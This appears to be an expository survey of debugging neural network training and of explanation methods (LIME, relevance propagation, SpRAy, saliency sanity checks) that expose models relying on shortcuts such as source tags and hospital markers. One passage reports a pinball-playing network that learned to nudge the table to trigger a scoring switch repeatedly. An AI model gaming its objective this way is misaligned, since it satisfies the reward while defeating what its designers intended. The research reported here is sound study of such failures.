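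Hochreiter (1998), in *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient*, sets out the analysis in English and rejects two obvious remedies. One is to use larger weights. With sigmoid units, every factor is below 1 as long as the weights stay below 4, so it seems that bigger weights should help. But a bigger weight usually makes the sum bigger too, which moves the unit to a flatter part of the curve. For a unit with a single input of 1, the factor behaves like this:

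| Weight | Slope of the sigmoid | Slope × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

The factor peaks at about 0.22 and then falls towards zero. It can exceed 1 only if other inputs cancel the large one and keep the sum near zero, which is how gradients in a sigmoid network can still explode. The other remedy, a higher learning rate, enlarges every update by the same proportion, so recent inputs still affect the updates more than old ones.

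His experiments fit this analysis. He used two sequences that begin with different symbols, continue identically, and end by repeating their first symbol. A network can predict the last symbol only if it has stored the first. With a gap of 4 steps, a standard gradient method succeeded in 78% of trials at a learning rate of 1 but only 22% at a rate of 10. With a gap of 10 steps, it never succeeded, whatever the learning rate. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design in which the error flows back through special units without shrinking, succeeded in every trial with a gap of 100 steps.

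That is a good intervention test, but the comparison changed two things at once, because LSTM also has units that protect stored values from irrelevant inputs.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi showed in 1994 that recurrent networks have more difficulty learning to connect two events as the gap between them grows. They identified a trade-off between learning efficiently by gradient descent and holding information for a long time. A network stores a value reliably if small disturbances to it die away. But then the effect of a small change in an early weight also dies away, and gradient descent depends on that effect. The vanishing gradient is therefore partly a consequence of reliable memory, so it is harder to remove than a bad setting.

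### What the formula left out

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, investigated why ordinary networks with several layers trained so badly from random starting weights. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) on datasets including small images of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. Throughout training, they recorded the units' outputs for the same 300 test images.

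In the sigmoid networks, the outputs of the last hidden layer soon fell to almost 0. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so hardly any error signal could pass back through the layer. A network with four hidden layers slowly recovered by itself, but one with five never did. On a loss curve, the problem looks like a plateau that may or may not end.

Glorot and Bengio's suggested explanation was that the lower layers compute nothing useful at first, so the output layer does better by ignoring them, and training pushes the last hidden layer's outputs towards 0. This does no harm with the hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, because that curve is steepest at 0. Sigmoid networks also avoided the problem if they started from weights learned in an earlier round of training without labels. Those networks had the same maximum slope of 0.25, so the limit on the slope can't be the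 whole explanation.

They also worked out what the starting weights should be. In a network with n units per layer, whose units start on the nearly straight part of their curve, each step back multiplies the variance of the error signal by n × Var(W), where Var(W) is the variance of the weights. The usual recipe made this number 1/3, so five layers would cut the variance to 1/243. Glorot and Bengio proposed

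Var(W) = 2 / (units in the layer below + units in the layer above)

which makes the number 1 when the layers are the same size. For hyperbolic tangent networks with five hidden layers, the new starting weights cut the error on the shapes from 27.15% to 15.60%. This is a cleaner test than the one with LSTM, since apart from the learning rate, which they tuned separately each time, only the starting weights differed. The gain was much smaller on other data, such as handwritten digits, where the error fell from 1.76% to 1.64%.

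Glorot and Bengio were surprised to find that, with the old recipe, the slopes for the weights were about the same size in every layer, even though the error signal shrank on its way down. Their formulas explain this. The slope for a weight is the error signal above it multiplied by the activity below it, and the activity shrank on the way up as the error signal shrank on the way down. Soon after training began, the lower layers had larger slopes. The variance formula holds only at the start, because training makes the weights and the activity depend on each other. Glorot and Bengio left many of their observations unexplained, including why hyperbolic tangent layers saturated one after another from the bottom up. They recommended monitoring activity and slopes throughout training.

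### Units that stop learning

Later networks often replaced the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(s) = max(0, s). Its slope is 1 for any positive sum, so an active ReLU passes the error signal back without shrinking it. For a negative sum, both the output and the slope are 0.

Suppose a ReLU receives an input x between 0 and 1 and computes max(0, 2x − 0.5). One oversized step of gradient descent changes this to max(0, 2x − 3). The sum 2x − 3 is at most −1, so the unit outputs 0 for every input. The slope for each of its weights contains the factor f′(s), which is also 0. Gradient descent therefore doesn't change those weights, however large the error is, and researchers call such a unit dead.

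A dead unit can revive if the layers below it change and send it different inputs. A dead unit in the first layer can't revive this way, because it receives the data directly. The weights that carry a dead unit's output to the next layer also stop changing, because their slopes are multiplied by that output, which is zero.

### How an expert diagnosed a stuck run with CNNVis

A developer who knows that units can die still needs a way to see whether they have died in a particular network with a million weights. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) introduced CNNVis, a tool that makes this visible in convolutional networks, which slide small sets of weights called filters across an image. From one snapshot of a network, CNNVis groups units that respond to similar images and draws the connections between the groups. The user can colour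 the connections by weight, by slope or by how much each weight has recently changed.

One of the experts who worked with the team had a network with ten convolutional layers. It classified CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, with an error of 11.33%. He then removed its final activation function and switched to a different loss, the hinge loss. The loss fell to about 2.0 and stuck there, when the model was still far from accurate. He had already added code to print debugging information, spent a long time reading it, and given up. With CNNVis he went through these steps:

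1. He coloured the connections by the relative change in their weights. Beyond the top two layers he could hardly see them, so those weights had almost stopped moving.
2. He coloured the connections by the weights themselves and saw that the overwhelming majority were negative.
3. He looked at how strongly the units responded to each class of image, and found groups in which every unit gave 0 for all ten classes.
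4. He opened the second, third and fourth groups of layers in turn. The share of units stuck at 0 grew towards the output.
5. He checked the sums entering those units, all of them ReLUs, and found that they were always negative.

From this he worked out what had happened. Each layer's inputs came from the ReLUs below, so they could not be negative. Multiplying them by mostly negative weights gave mostly negative sums. The next ReLUs turned the negative sums into zeros, so the weights stopped updating.

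He fixed this by adding batch normalisation before every ReLU. The normalisation shifts and rescales the sums across a batch of examples, so that many are positive even if most weights are negative. The new network trained properly and reached an average error of 9.43%.

The explanation of how negative weights led to frozen weights is convincing, because each step follows from simple arithmetic and he could see each one on the screen. But the paper does not explain why the weights turned negative after he changed the final activation function and the loss together. Undoing one change at a time would have been an easy way to find out which mattered.

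The remedy's success is also weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it looks. Developers already used batch normalisation to speed up training and keep it from getting stuck, so it might have fixed the run even if the diagnosis had been wrong. The repaired network also did better than the original, which had never been stuck, so the changes probably did more than remove the fault.

CNNVis also helped with a network that did converge but performed poorly. When another expert doubled the number of convolutional layers, the error rose from 11.33% to 14.77%. He found several consecutive layers in which almost all the weights were positive. Positive weights and non-negative inputs give positive sums, which a ReLU passes on unchanged, so together these layers did little more than one layer could. He concluded that the layers were redundant and might be hurting performance, which he could not have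 learned from the loss alone.

### A first diagnosis that turned out to be incomplete

A single snapshot helps only if the expert knows which moment to look at. *Analyzing the Training Processes of Deep Generative Models* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced DGMTracker, a tool that displays how weights, slopes and activity change over a whole training run. An expert used it on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into random variables and reconstructs it from them. The network's loss always turned into "not a number", the code for an invalid calculation, after 10,000 to 30,000 steps, depending on the random seed.

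In the run he examined, this happened at step 24,397, shortly after a very large loss at step 24,384. He traced the jump back to a layer that produced the logarithm of a variance, and from there to a single image with a bright green background. DGMTracker can also show how much each unit contributes to another unit's output, and here it showed a large contribution from the green background. He replaced the image, which seemed to be the cause, and trained again, but the network failed in the same way at around step 300,000, this time on a picture of a plane against a blue sky.

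The green image had triggered the failure but wasn't the root cause. If the expert had stopped the second run at step 200,000, he would have been wrong despite having a plausible explanation, a contribution display that supported it and a successful repair.

He found the real weakness by thinking about the layer itself. The network computed a variance from its logarithm, y, as eʸ. When y rises from 5 to 10, the variance jumps from about 148 to about 22,000, and random values drawn with that variance can be very large. He replaced eʸ with log(1 + eʸ), which rises only from about 5 to about 10 over the same range, and the failure did not return. He had often seen this kind of error before and had tried to prevent it by limiting the size of the slopes or weights, but that worked only some of the time and slowed training.

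In another case from the same paper, gradients vanished for a reason other than depth. An expert trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Training got stuck within eight steps. The gradients were close to zero even in the discriminator's last layer, where backpropagation starts, so a long product of small factors could not be the cause. The discriminator had learned almost at once to score generated images near 0 and real ones near 1, where the loss was nearly flat. Starting weights of the kind Glorot and Bengio proposed would probably not have helped.

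### Dead filters in a run that looked healthy

A separate team, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018), worked at a larger scale in *DeepTracker*, recording the training of ResNet-50, a network with 50 weighted layers, on about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The experts found that two of the 64 filters in the first layer had not changed during the entire run. The overall error curve did not show this, because the network had trained well.

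The experts suspected that the two filters were dead ReLUs, caused by a high learning rate at the start of training. They had spread the training over 32 processors and followed a common rule of thumb by raising the learning rate in proportion to the larger batches. Switching off the two filters made no difference to performance, whereas switching off other filters in the same layer caused a few thousand more mistakes. This confirmed that the two filters did nothing, so the experts removed them to make the model faster.

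It did not confirm why the filters had died. The team recommended starting with a lower learning rate, but they reported no run where this kept the filters alive. They also kept records only every 1,600 steps, too rarely to show a single oversized step.

DeepTracker also shows that mostly negative weights, which did harm in the CNNVis case, do not necessarily mean that a run is failing. In this healthy run, the average weight of every convolutional layer soon became negative, and after some thought the experts considered this reasonable. This fits the earlier diagnosis that negative weights did harm by keeping the sums below zero, because ResNet-50 includes batch normalisation.

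### A handful of experts, looking back

The evidence for all three tools consists mostly of case studies with a few experts, some of whom helped build the tools. Six researchers, three of whom co-wrote the paper, worked on CNNVis for a year. DGMTracker's developers held workshops with twenty specialists, but then worked mainly with one group of seven, two of whom co-wrote its paper. Three experts helped develop DeepTracker, and about thirty others saw it later and mostly liked it.

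The CNNVis expert had failed to diagnose his run with ordinary debugging, which is some evidence that the display helped. But nobody gave the same broken runs to one group of experts with a tool and another group without it. The papers also don't report how often an expert looked at a failed run and found nothing, so readers can't estimate a success rate. The cases show that these tools can lead a skilled person to a cause. They are weak evidence of how well a less experienced developer would do, because the expert had to know what to look at next at every step.

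The developers reported other limits. CNNVis showed one snapshot at a time, and its developers found it hard to choose representative snapshots and compare them. DGMTracker covered the whole run, but the autoencoder, with only 220,000 weights, produced more than 5 terabytes of records. The team reduced this to 6.25 gigabytes by keeping only some of the snapshots and recalculating the activity when an expert asked for it.

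All three tools worked only after training had finished, but a large run could take weeks, and the experts wanted to stop a bad one early. In their 2017 survey, Liu and colleagues suggested showing partial results during training. Work in that direction has continued, for example in *Progressive Monitoring of Generative Model Training Evolution* (Prasad, Vilanova and Pezzotti, 2024).

Nobody can watch a screen for weeks, so live displays would also need some way to alert the expert. The survey described accurate automatic detection of anomalies as an unsolved problem, and programs that check for known faults came later. DeepTracker made a start with a simple rule that flagged a step if many images of one class had been consistently right or wrong for a while and then suddenly switched. Three peaks in the overall error lined up with flagged steps. But the experts had to choose how long "a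 while" was and how many switches were enough, and the results were sensitive to both choices. The rule also showed only when something had happened, and the experts could not explain some of the patterns they found.

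## Explanation methods uncover models that are right for the wrong reasons, 2015 to 2021

A model can converge in training and do well on its test, yet still fail in a way that neither result shows. Developers usually split one collection of examples at random, train on one part and test on the rest, so any accidental pattern in the collection appears in both parts. A model that relies on the pattern gets both the training and test answers right for the same bad reason, and goes wrong on data without the pattern.

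Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation, and a model that uses one has learned a shortcut. They also call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, a name that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces to a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see the face.

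In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used a well-known collection of newsgroup messages to train a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It got 94.0% of the test messages right, but its accuracy was only 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the team removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained another version, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by test score would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

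### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the ability to run the model. It works like this:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make several thousand copies of the input, each with some parts missing.
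3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model that predicts the recorded outputs from the parts present, using only a few parts.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here x is the original input, z is a copy, z′ lists the parts that the copy still has, and f(z) is the complex model's output. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ controls how fast. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits the number of parts.

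Suppose a classifier scores a message 0.90 for atheism. The score falls to 0.40 without the word "Posting", 0.85 without "God" and 0.35 without either. A simple model that fits these outputs is 0.35 + 0.50 × (Posting present) + 0.05 × (God present). A reader can see from the weights that the classifier relied mostly on "Posting", which has nothing to do with atheism.

LIME's simple model is a surrogate that imitates the complex model only near one input. Some surrogates match a model almost everywhere except at its errors. LIME avoids part of this problem because a user can request a new surrogate around the prediction that surprised them. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten features for any prediction, and its explanations included more than 90% of those features.

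The explanation can still be wrong if the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the input. LIME also relies on randomly altered copies of the input, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can express. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches will explain why, because every patch is sepia.

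Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure for judging a whole model, which picks a few predictions whose explanations together cover the most important features. They then recruited people online who had no expertise in machine learning and asked them to mark words that the newsgroup classifier should not use. After three rounds, which took a person just under 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, even though the participants did not know those pages existed.

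### A classifier built to be wrong

LIME's most famous example is a classifier that confused huskies with wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made it bad by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

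They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered some questions, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered them again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
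| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the photographs already contained a strong clue, since the classifier's only two errors were the two animals on the wrong background. Twelve students had mentioned the snow before they saw any explanation. No comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the other students might have noticed the snow anyway. The students also didn't judge a good classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations lower trust only in bad models. Weller later cited the case without mentioning that the researchers had planted the fault, which makes the fault sound like a discovery.

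### Tracing a score back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation explains a prediction without making altered copies. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed it as a way to divide a classifier's output among the pixels of an image. It starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. If Rⱼ is the share of the score, or relevance, that unit j has received, then each unit i in the layer below gets

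Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, usually its output multiplied by the weight between them. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below, those units get 4 and 2. The total stays the same in every layer, a property that *What is relevant in a text document?* calls a conservation principle, so the pixels' relevances add up to the model's score. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the fractions become enormous, and practical versions adjust the rule to keep them stable.

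Conservation guarantees that the method accounts for the whole score, but many other divisions would add up to the same total, so the method's division may be wrong. A heat map made this way is best treated as a hypothesis about what the model relied on.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used the method to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other an older type called a Fisher vector classifier. The neural network was better overall, but the two were almost equal on horses, with average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the others.

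The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but for some images the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a small source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website.

The team tested this explanation by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These intervention tests are much stronger evidence than the heat map alone. They also provide a contrastive explanation of why the classifier labels one picture a horse but not an otherwise identical one.

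The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them. It did not detect a boat in a picture of a shipwreck on land, and predicted "aeroplane" instead.

Sometimes a heat map only shows people where to look. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played a pinball video game better than humans. As training went on, its heat maps stopped highlighting the flippers. The researchers watched the games and saw that the network was nudging the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a scoring switch. The video game allowed this, but a real pinball machine would probably have ended the game.

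### Grouping heat maps to find unusual strategies

Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues added spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heat map for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size, for example 20 by 20.
3. Link each heat map to the ones most similar to it.
4. Estimate how many separate groups the links form.
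5. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether any of them looks suspicious.

For the fourth step, let W be a matrix with a 1 for each linked pair of heat maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal matrix with the number of links each heat map has. The matrix D − W has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group. Real groups usually overlap a little, so the program looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump to larger ones.

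SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. One contained horses with riders, another contained hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and two contained source tags, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

It also exposed a fault in the neural network. The team had made each photograph square by adding strips that copied the pixels at its edge. In photographs of aeroplanes these strips were often plain blue, and the network had learned to treat them as evidence of an aeroplane. To test this, the team filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and plain sky-blue strips tended to raise the aeroplane score of photographs that contained no aeroplane. The network did not depend mainly on the strips, but what it had learned from them could cause false alarms when a camera was pointed at an empty sky.

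SpRAy can find a shortcut that produces the same pattern in many heat maps. If a fault affects only three images in ten thousand, their heat maps would be unlikely to form a group.

### The pneumonia model that people could read

Rich Caruana and colleagues published their pneumonia model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). As described earlier, it gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death, because in the past they had received more aggressive treatment. They found this without LIME or heat maps. Their model was additive, which means that it worked out a patient's risk by adding separate terms for age, asthma and the other inputs, along with some terms for pairs of inputs:

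risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Anyone could plot each term and see how it changed the score. The asthma term was part of the model's own calculation, so the explanation didn't rely on a surrogate that might misrepresent the model. The researcher Cynthia Rudin later used this advantage to argue for readable models in high-stakes decisions.

Unlike the source tag, the asthma pattern would probably hold up in a test at another hospital, because doctors there also give asthma patients extra care. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show the chest tubes used to treat them, so a model could learn to detect the tubes. It might then miss emergency department patients who have not yet been treated.

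### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues tested whether neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays work at new hospitals, using 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

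A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain because just 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia, but the drop was statistically significant.

Much of the high score came from the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. Most X-rays with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai and most without it from NIH, so in nearly three quarters of the pairs used to calculate AUC, the hospital alone is enough to get the order right. Ranking patients only by hospital scored 0.861. When the team tested their network on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

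To use this shortcut, a network must recognise the hospital from the image. The researchers trained a separate network to do that, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

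These heat maps show what a network can use to recognise a hospital. They don't show that the pneumonia network used it. The better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed how common pneumonia was at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
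| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did at those hospitals and, in general, the worse they did in Indiana. When the rates were equal, the gap almost disappeared. This result, obtained without a heat map, is what the shortcut explanation predicts.

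### COVID-19 models and the markers on the film

Many early models for detecting COVID-19 had a worse version of this problem because their developers took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They also built a second dataset, from a single region of Spain, that they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. Models trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset.

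The team then used heat maps to look for the shortcuts. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. The team also trained generative adversarial networks to turn negative X-rays into ones that looked positive, and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the images.

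Again, editing images gave the strongest evidence. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about a half. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. But the positive image's predicted probability was still almost 99% after the swap, so the marker was only one of the cues. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners also raised its score, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

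DeGrave and colleagues found the difference in positioning in both datasets. A model that used it could still do fairly well at a new hospital, so passing an external test does not prove that a model has learned to recognise the disease. Explanations could reveal this reliance on positioning, which was not visible in the test score.

A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcuts as a major reason.

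### Who already knew what to look for

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanation should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients, and there is a strong argument for this. A test set of any size can't distinguish a model that recognises horses from one that recognises source tags if the tags are in the test set too. An explanation adds evidence about how the model reached its answers. The person reading it needn't have thought of source tags beforehand, since anyone who knows what a horse looks like can see that a tag in the corner isn't part of one. Explanations should therefore let even people who know nothing about machine learning spot hidden failures before the model does any harm.

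That argument depends on people finding faults that they did not already suspect, and several of the famous cases are weak evidence of this:

| Case | Origin of the fault | What first pointed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Husky and wolf | The researchers planted it | They knew from the start |
| Horse and source tag | Photographs from one website | A heat map |
| Aeroplane and blue strips | The team's own image preparation | Groups of heat maps |
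| Pneumonia and asthma | Past medical treatment | A readable rule |
| Pneumonia X-rays | Different disease rates at two hospitals | Tests at other hospitals |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Separate sources for sick and healthy patients | Knowledge of how developers had collected the data |

Caruana's team already knew about the asthma pattern from a 1990s pneumonia project, in which a system that learned readable rules had found it. That discovery helped persuade the researchers not to use a more accurate neural network on patients. The 2015 model showed that a more accurate method could still expose the pattern. Readable models exposed it both times, so the case supports using such models more than it supports explaining unreadable ones afterwards.

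In the COVID-19 case, the researchers had reason to doubt the models before they applied explanation methods. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, they had reasoned that the shortage of data made such models likely to learn shortcuts. They then saw performance drop on other data. The explanation methods were valuable for identifying which shortcuts the models used, but someone with no reason to doubt the models might have looked at a few heat maps with highlighted lungs and been reassured. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, said that the problems only become clear after looking at many images.

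A network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this obvious shortcut only when they looked through the images themselves.

The horse and aeroplane faults are much better evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the source tags went unnoticed for almost a decade, although many researchers used the photographs, and would probably have stayed hidden without methods like theirs. Comparing the two classifiers' scores would not have singled out horses. But they accept that a very attentive person might have spotted the tags, and nobody had tried a systematic search for them without heat maps. The aeroplane fault is the most convincing case,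 because the team introduced it by accident and missed it when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

Both faults were also easy to recognise once someone saw them. In some of their simulations, Ribeiro and colleagues labelled a quarter of the features untrustworthy and assumed that users could tell which ones. Other shortcuts have no obvious location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that the positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, differed in sharpness and contrast. A model that relied on the sharpness of the lungs could produce a heat map that highlighted the lungs, as a good model would. The researchers found these shortcuts by training networks to detect each one, so they had to think of a shortcut such as sharpness before they could find it.

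The published discoveries also can't show how often explanations miss a fault, because nobody knew how many faults the models had. To measure this miss rate, researchers have to plant faults and hide them from the people looking for them, which they began to do in controlled tests.

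## Do explanations reveal failures nobody suspected? Tests from 2018 onwards

From 2018 onwards, researchers deliberately made faulty models by scrambling a network's weights, shuffling its labels or planting a shortcut, and then checked whether the explanations revealed the fault.

### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps change when random numbers replace a network's trained weights. This is a modest requirement for a map that explains what the network learned, because a random network has learned nothing. They used Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothes. They randomised the layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output, and redrew the heat maps after each step.

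Two methods, the gradient and GradCAM, clearly passed. The gradient scores a pixel by how steeply the output changes with it, and GradCAM does a similar calculation on the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which also works backwards from the output but discards negative values on the way, failed completely. Its heat maps looked the same even when every weight was random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp boundaries without using a model. A developer who used guided backpropagation to look for faults in a network would mostly be studying the edges in the photograph.

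In a second check, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Yet for a picture of a 0, several methods produced a heat map in the shape of a 0, which could easily be mistaken for a sensible explanation.

Integrated gradients, a popular method, fell in between. It starts from a baseline such as a black image, changes it gradually into the real one, and averages each pixel's gradient along the way:

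score of pixel j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average of ∂f/∂xⱼ on the path from b to x

Here x is the image, b is the baseline and f is the output. If the image is a white digit on black, a background pixel has the same value as the baseline, so its score is 0 whatever the network has learned. Only the digit's pixels can have nonzero scores.

This explains the familiar shape. It also partly defends the method, because the scores themselves did differ, although people looking at the picture would have missed the change. On Inception v3, the correlation between the old and new scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, provided that the calculation distinguished positive from negative scores.

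*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends the methods on other grounds, arguing that the choice of tasks distorted the results. If the digit is the only thing in the picture, even good explanations of two very different networks may both highlight the digit. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) still counts only two methods that fully passed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the check a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. Researchers still use it. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, whose heat maps changed a lot when its weights were made random. But the check can only rule methods out, because a heat map can depend on the weights and still not show what is wrong with them.

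### Four planted bugs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted bugs and compared 15 attribution methods on them. They used structural similarity to measure how alike two heat maps looked. This score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise.

| Bug | How the team planted it | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird in front of sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | The background stood out |
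| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Almost the same picture for a right and a wrong label |
| Altered weights | Randomised a trained network from the top down | Several methods did not react to the upper layers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothes to networks trained on other things | Often much the same picture as from a network trained on clothes |

The heat maps succeeded only on the background bug. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in the picture, so it had learned the shortcut, and the heat maps did highlight the background. How well they did depends on the comparison. Against an ideal heat map with all the weight on the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. The higher range of 0.78 to 0.98 comes from adjusting the ideal with each method's own heat map of the empty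 background, which raises a method's score when its own heat maps are similar to each other.

For wrong labels, the similarity between the two heat maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The heat maps could still be accurate, because a network that has memorised "bird" for a photograph of a dog may well base that prediction on the dog. The fault is in the label, and a heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues found early signs that a different kind of explanation, which ranks the training examples by their influence on a prediction, might do better.

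Guided backpropagation was again among the methods whose explanations did not depend on the upper layers, as was one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse classifier's source tag. Heat maps for unfamiliar inputs again looked alike but ranked pixels differently. For a piece of clothing, the gradient heat map from a network trained on digits had a similarity of 0.70 with the one from a network trained on clothing, but the two pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated.

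The team also recruited 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a program that identifies dog breeds. They saw photographs, predictions and one of three kinds of heat map, then rated how likely they were to recommend the program, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). SmoothGrad, one of the three, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The median ratings for three of the programs were:

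| Program | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the program trained on wrong labels, as well as those with altered weights or given unfamiliar breeds. But they said they did so mainly because the predictions were wrong, which they could have seen without a heat map.

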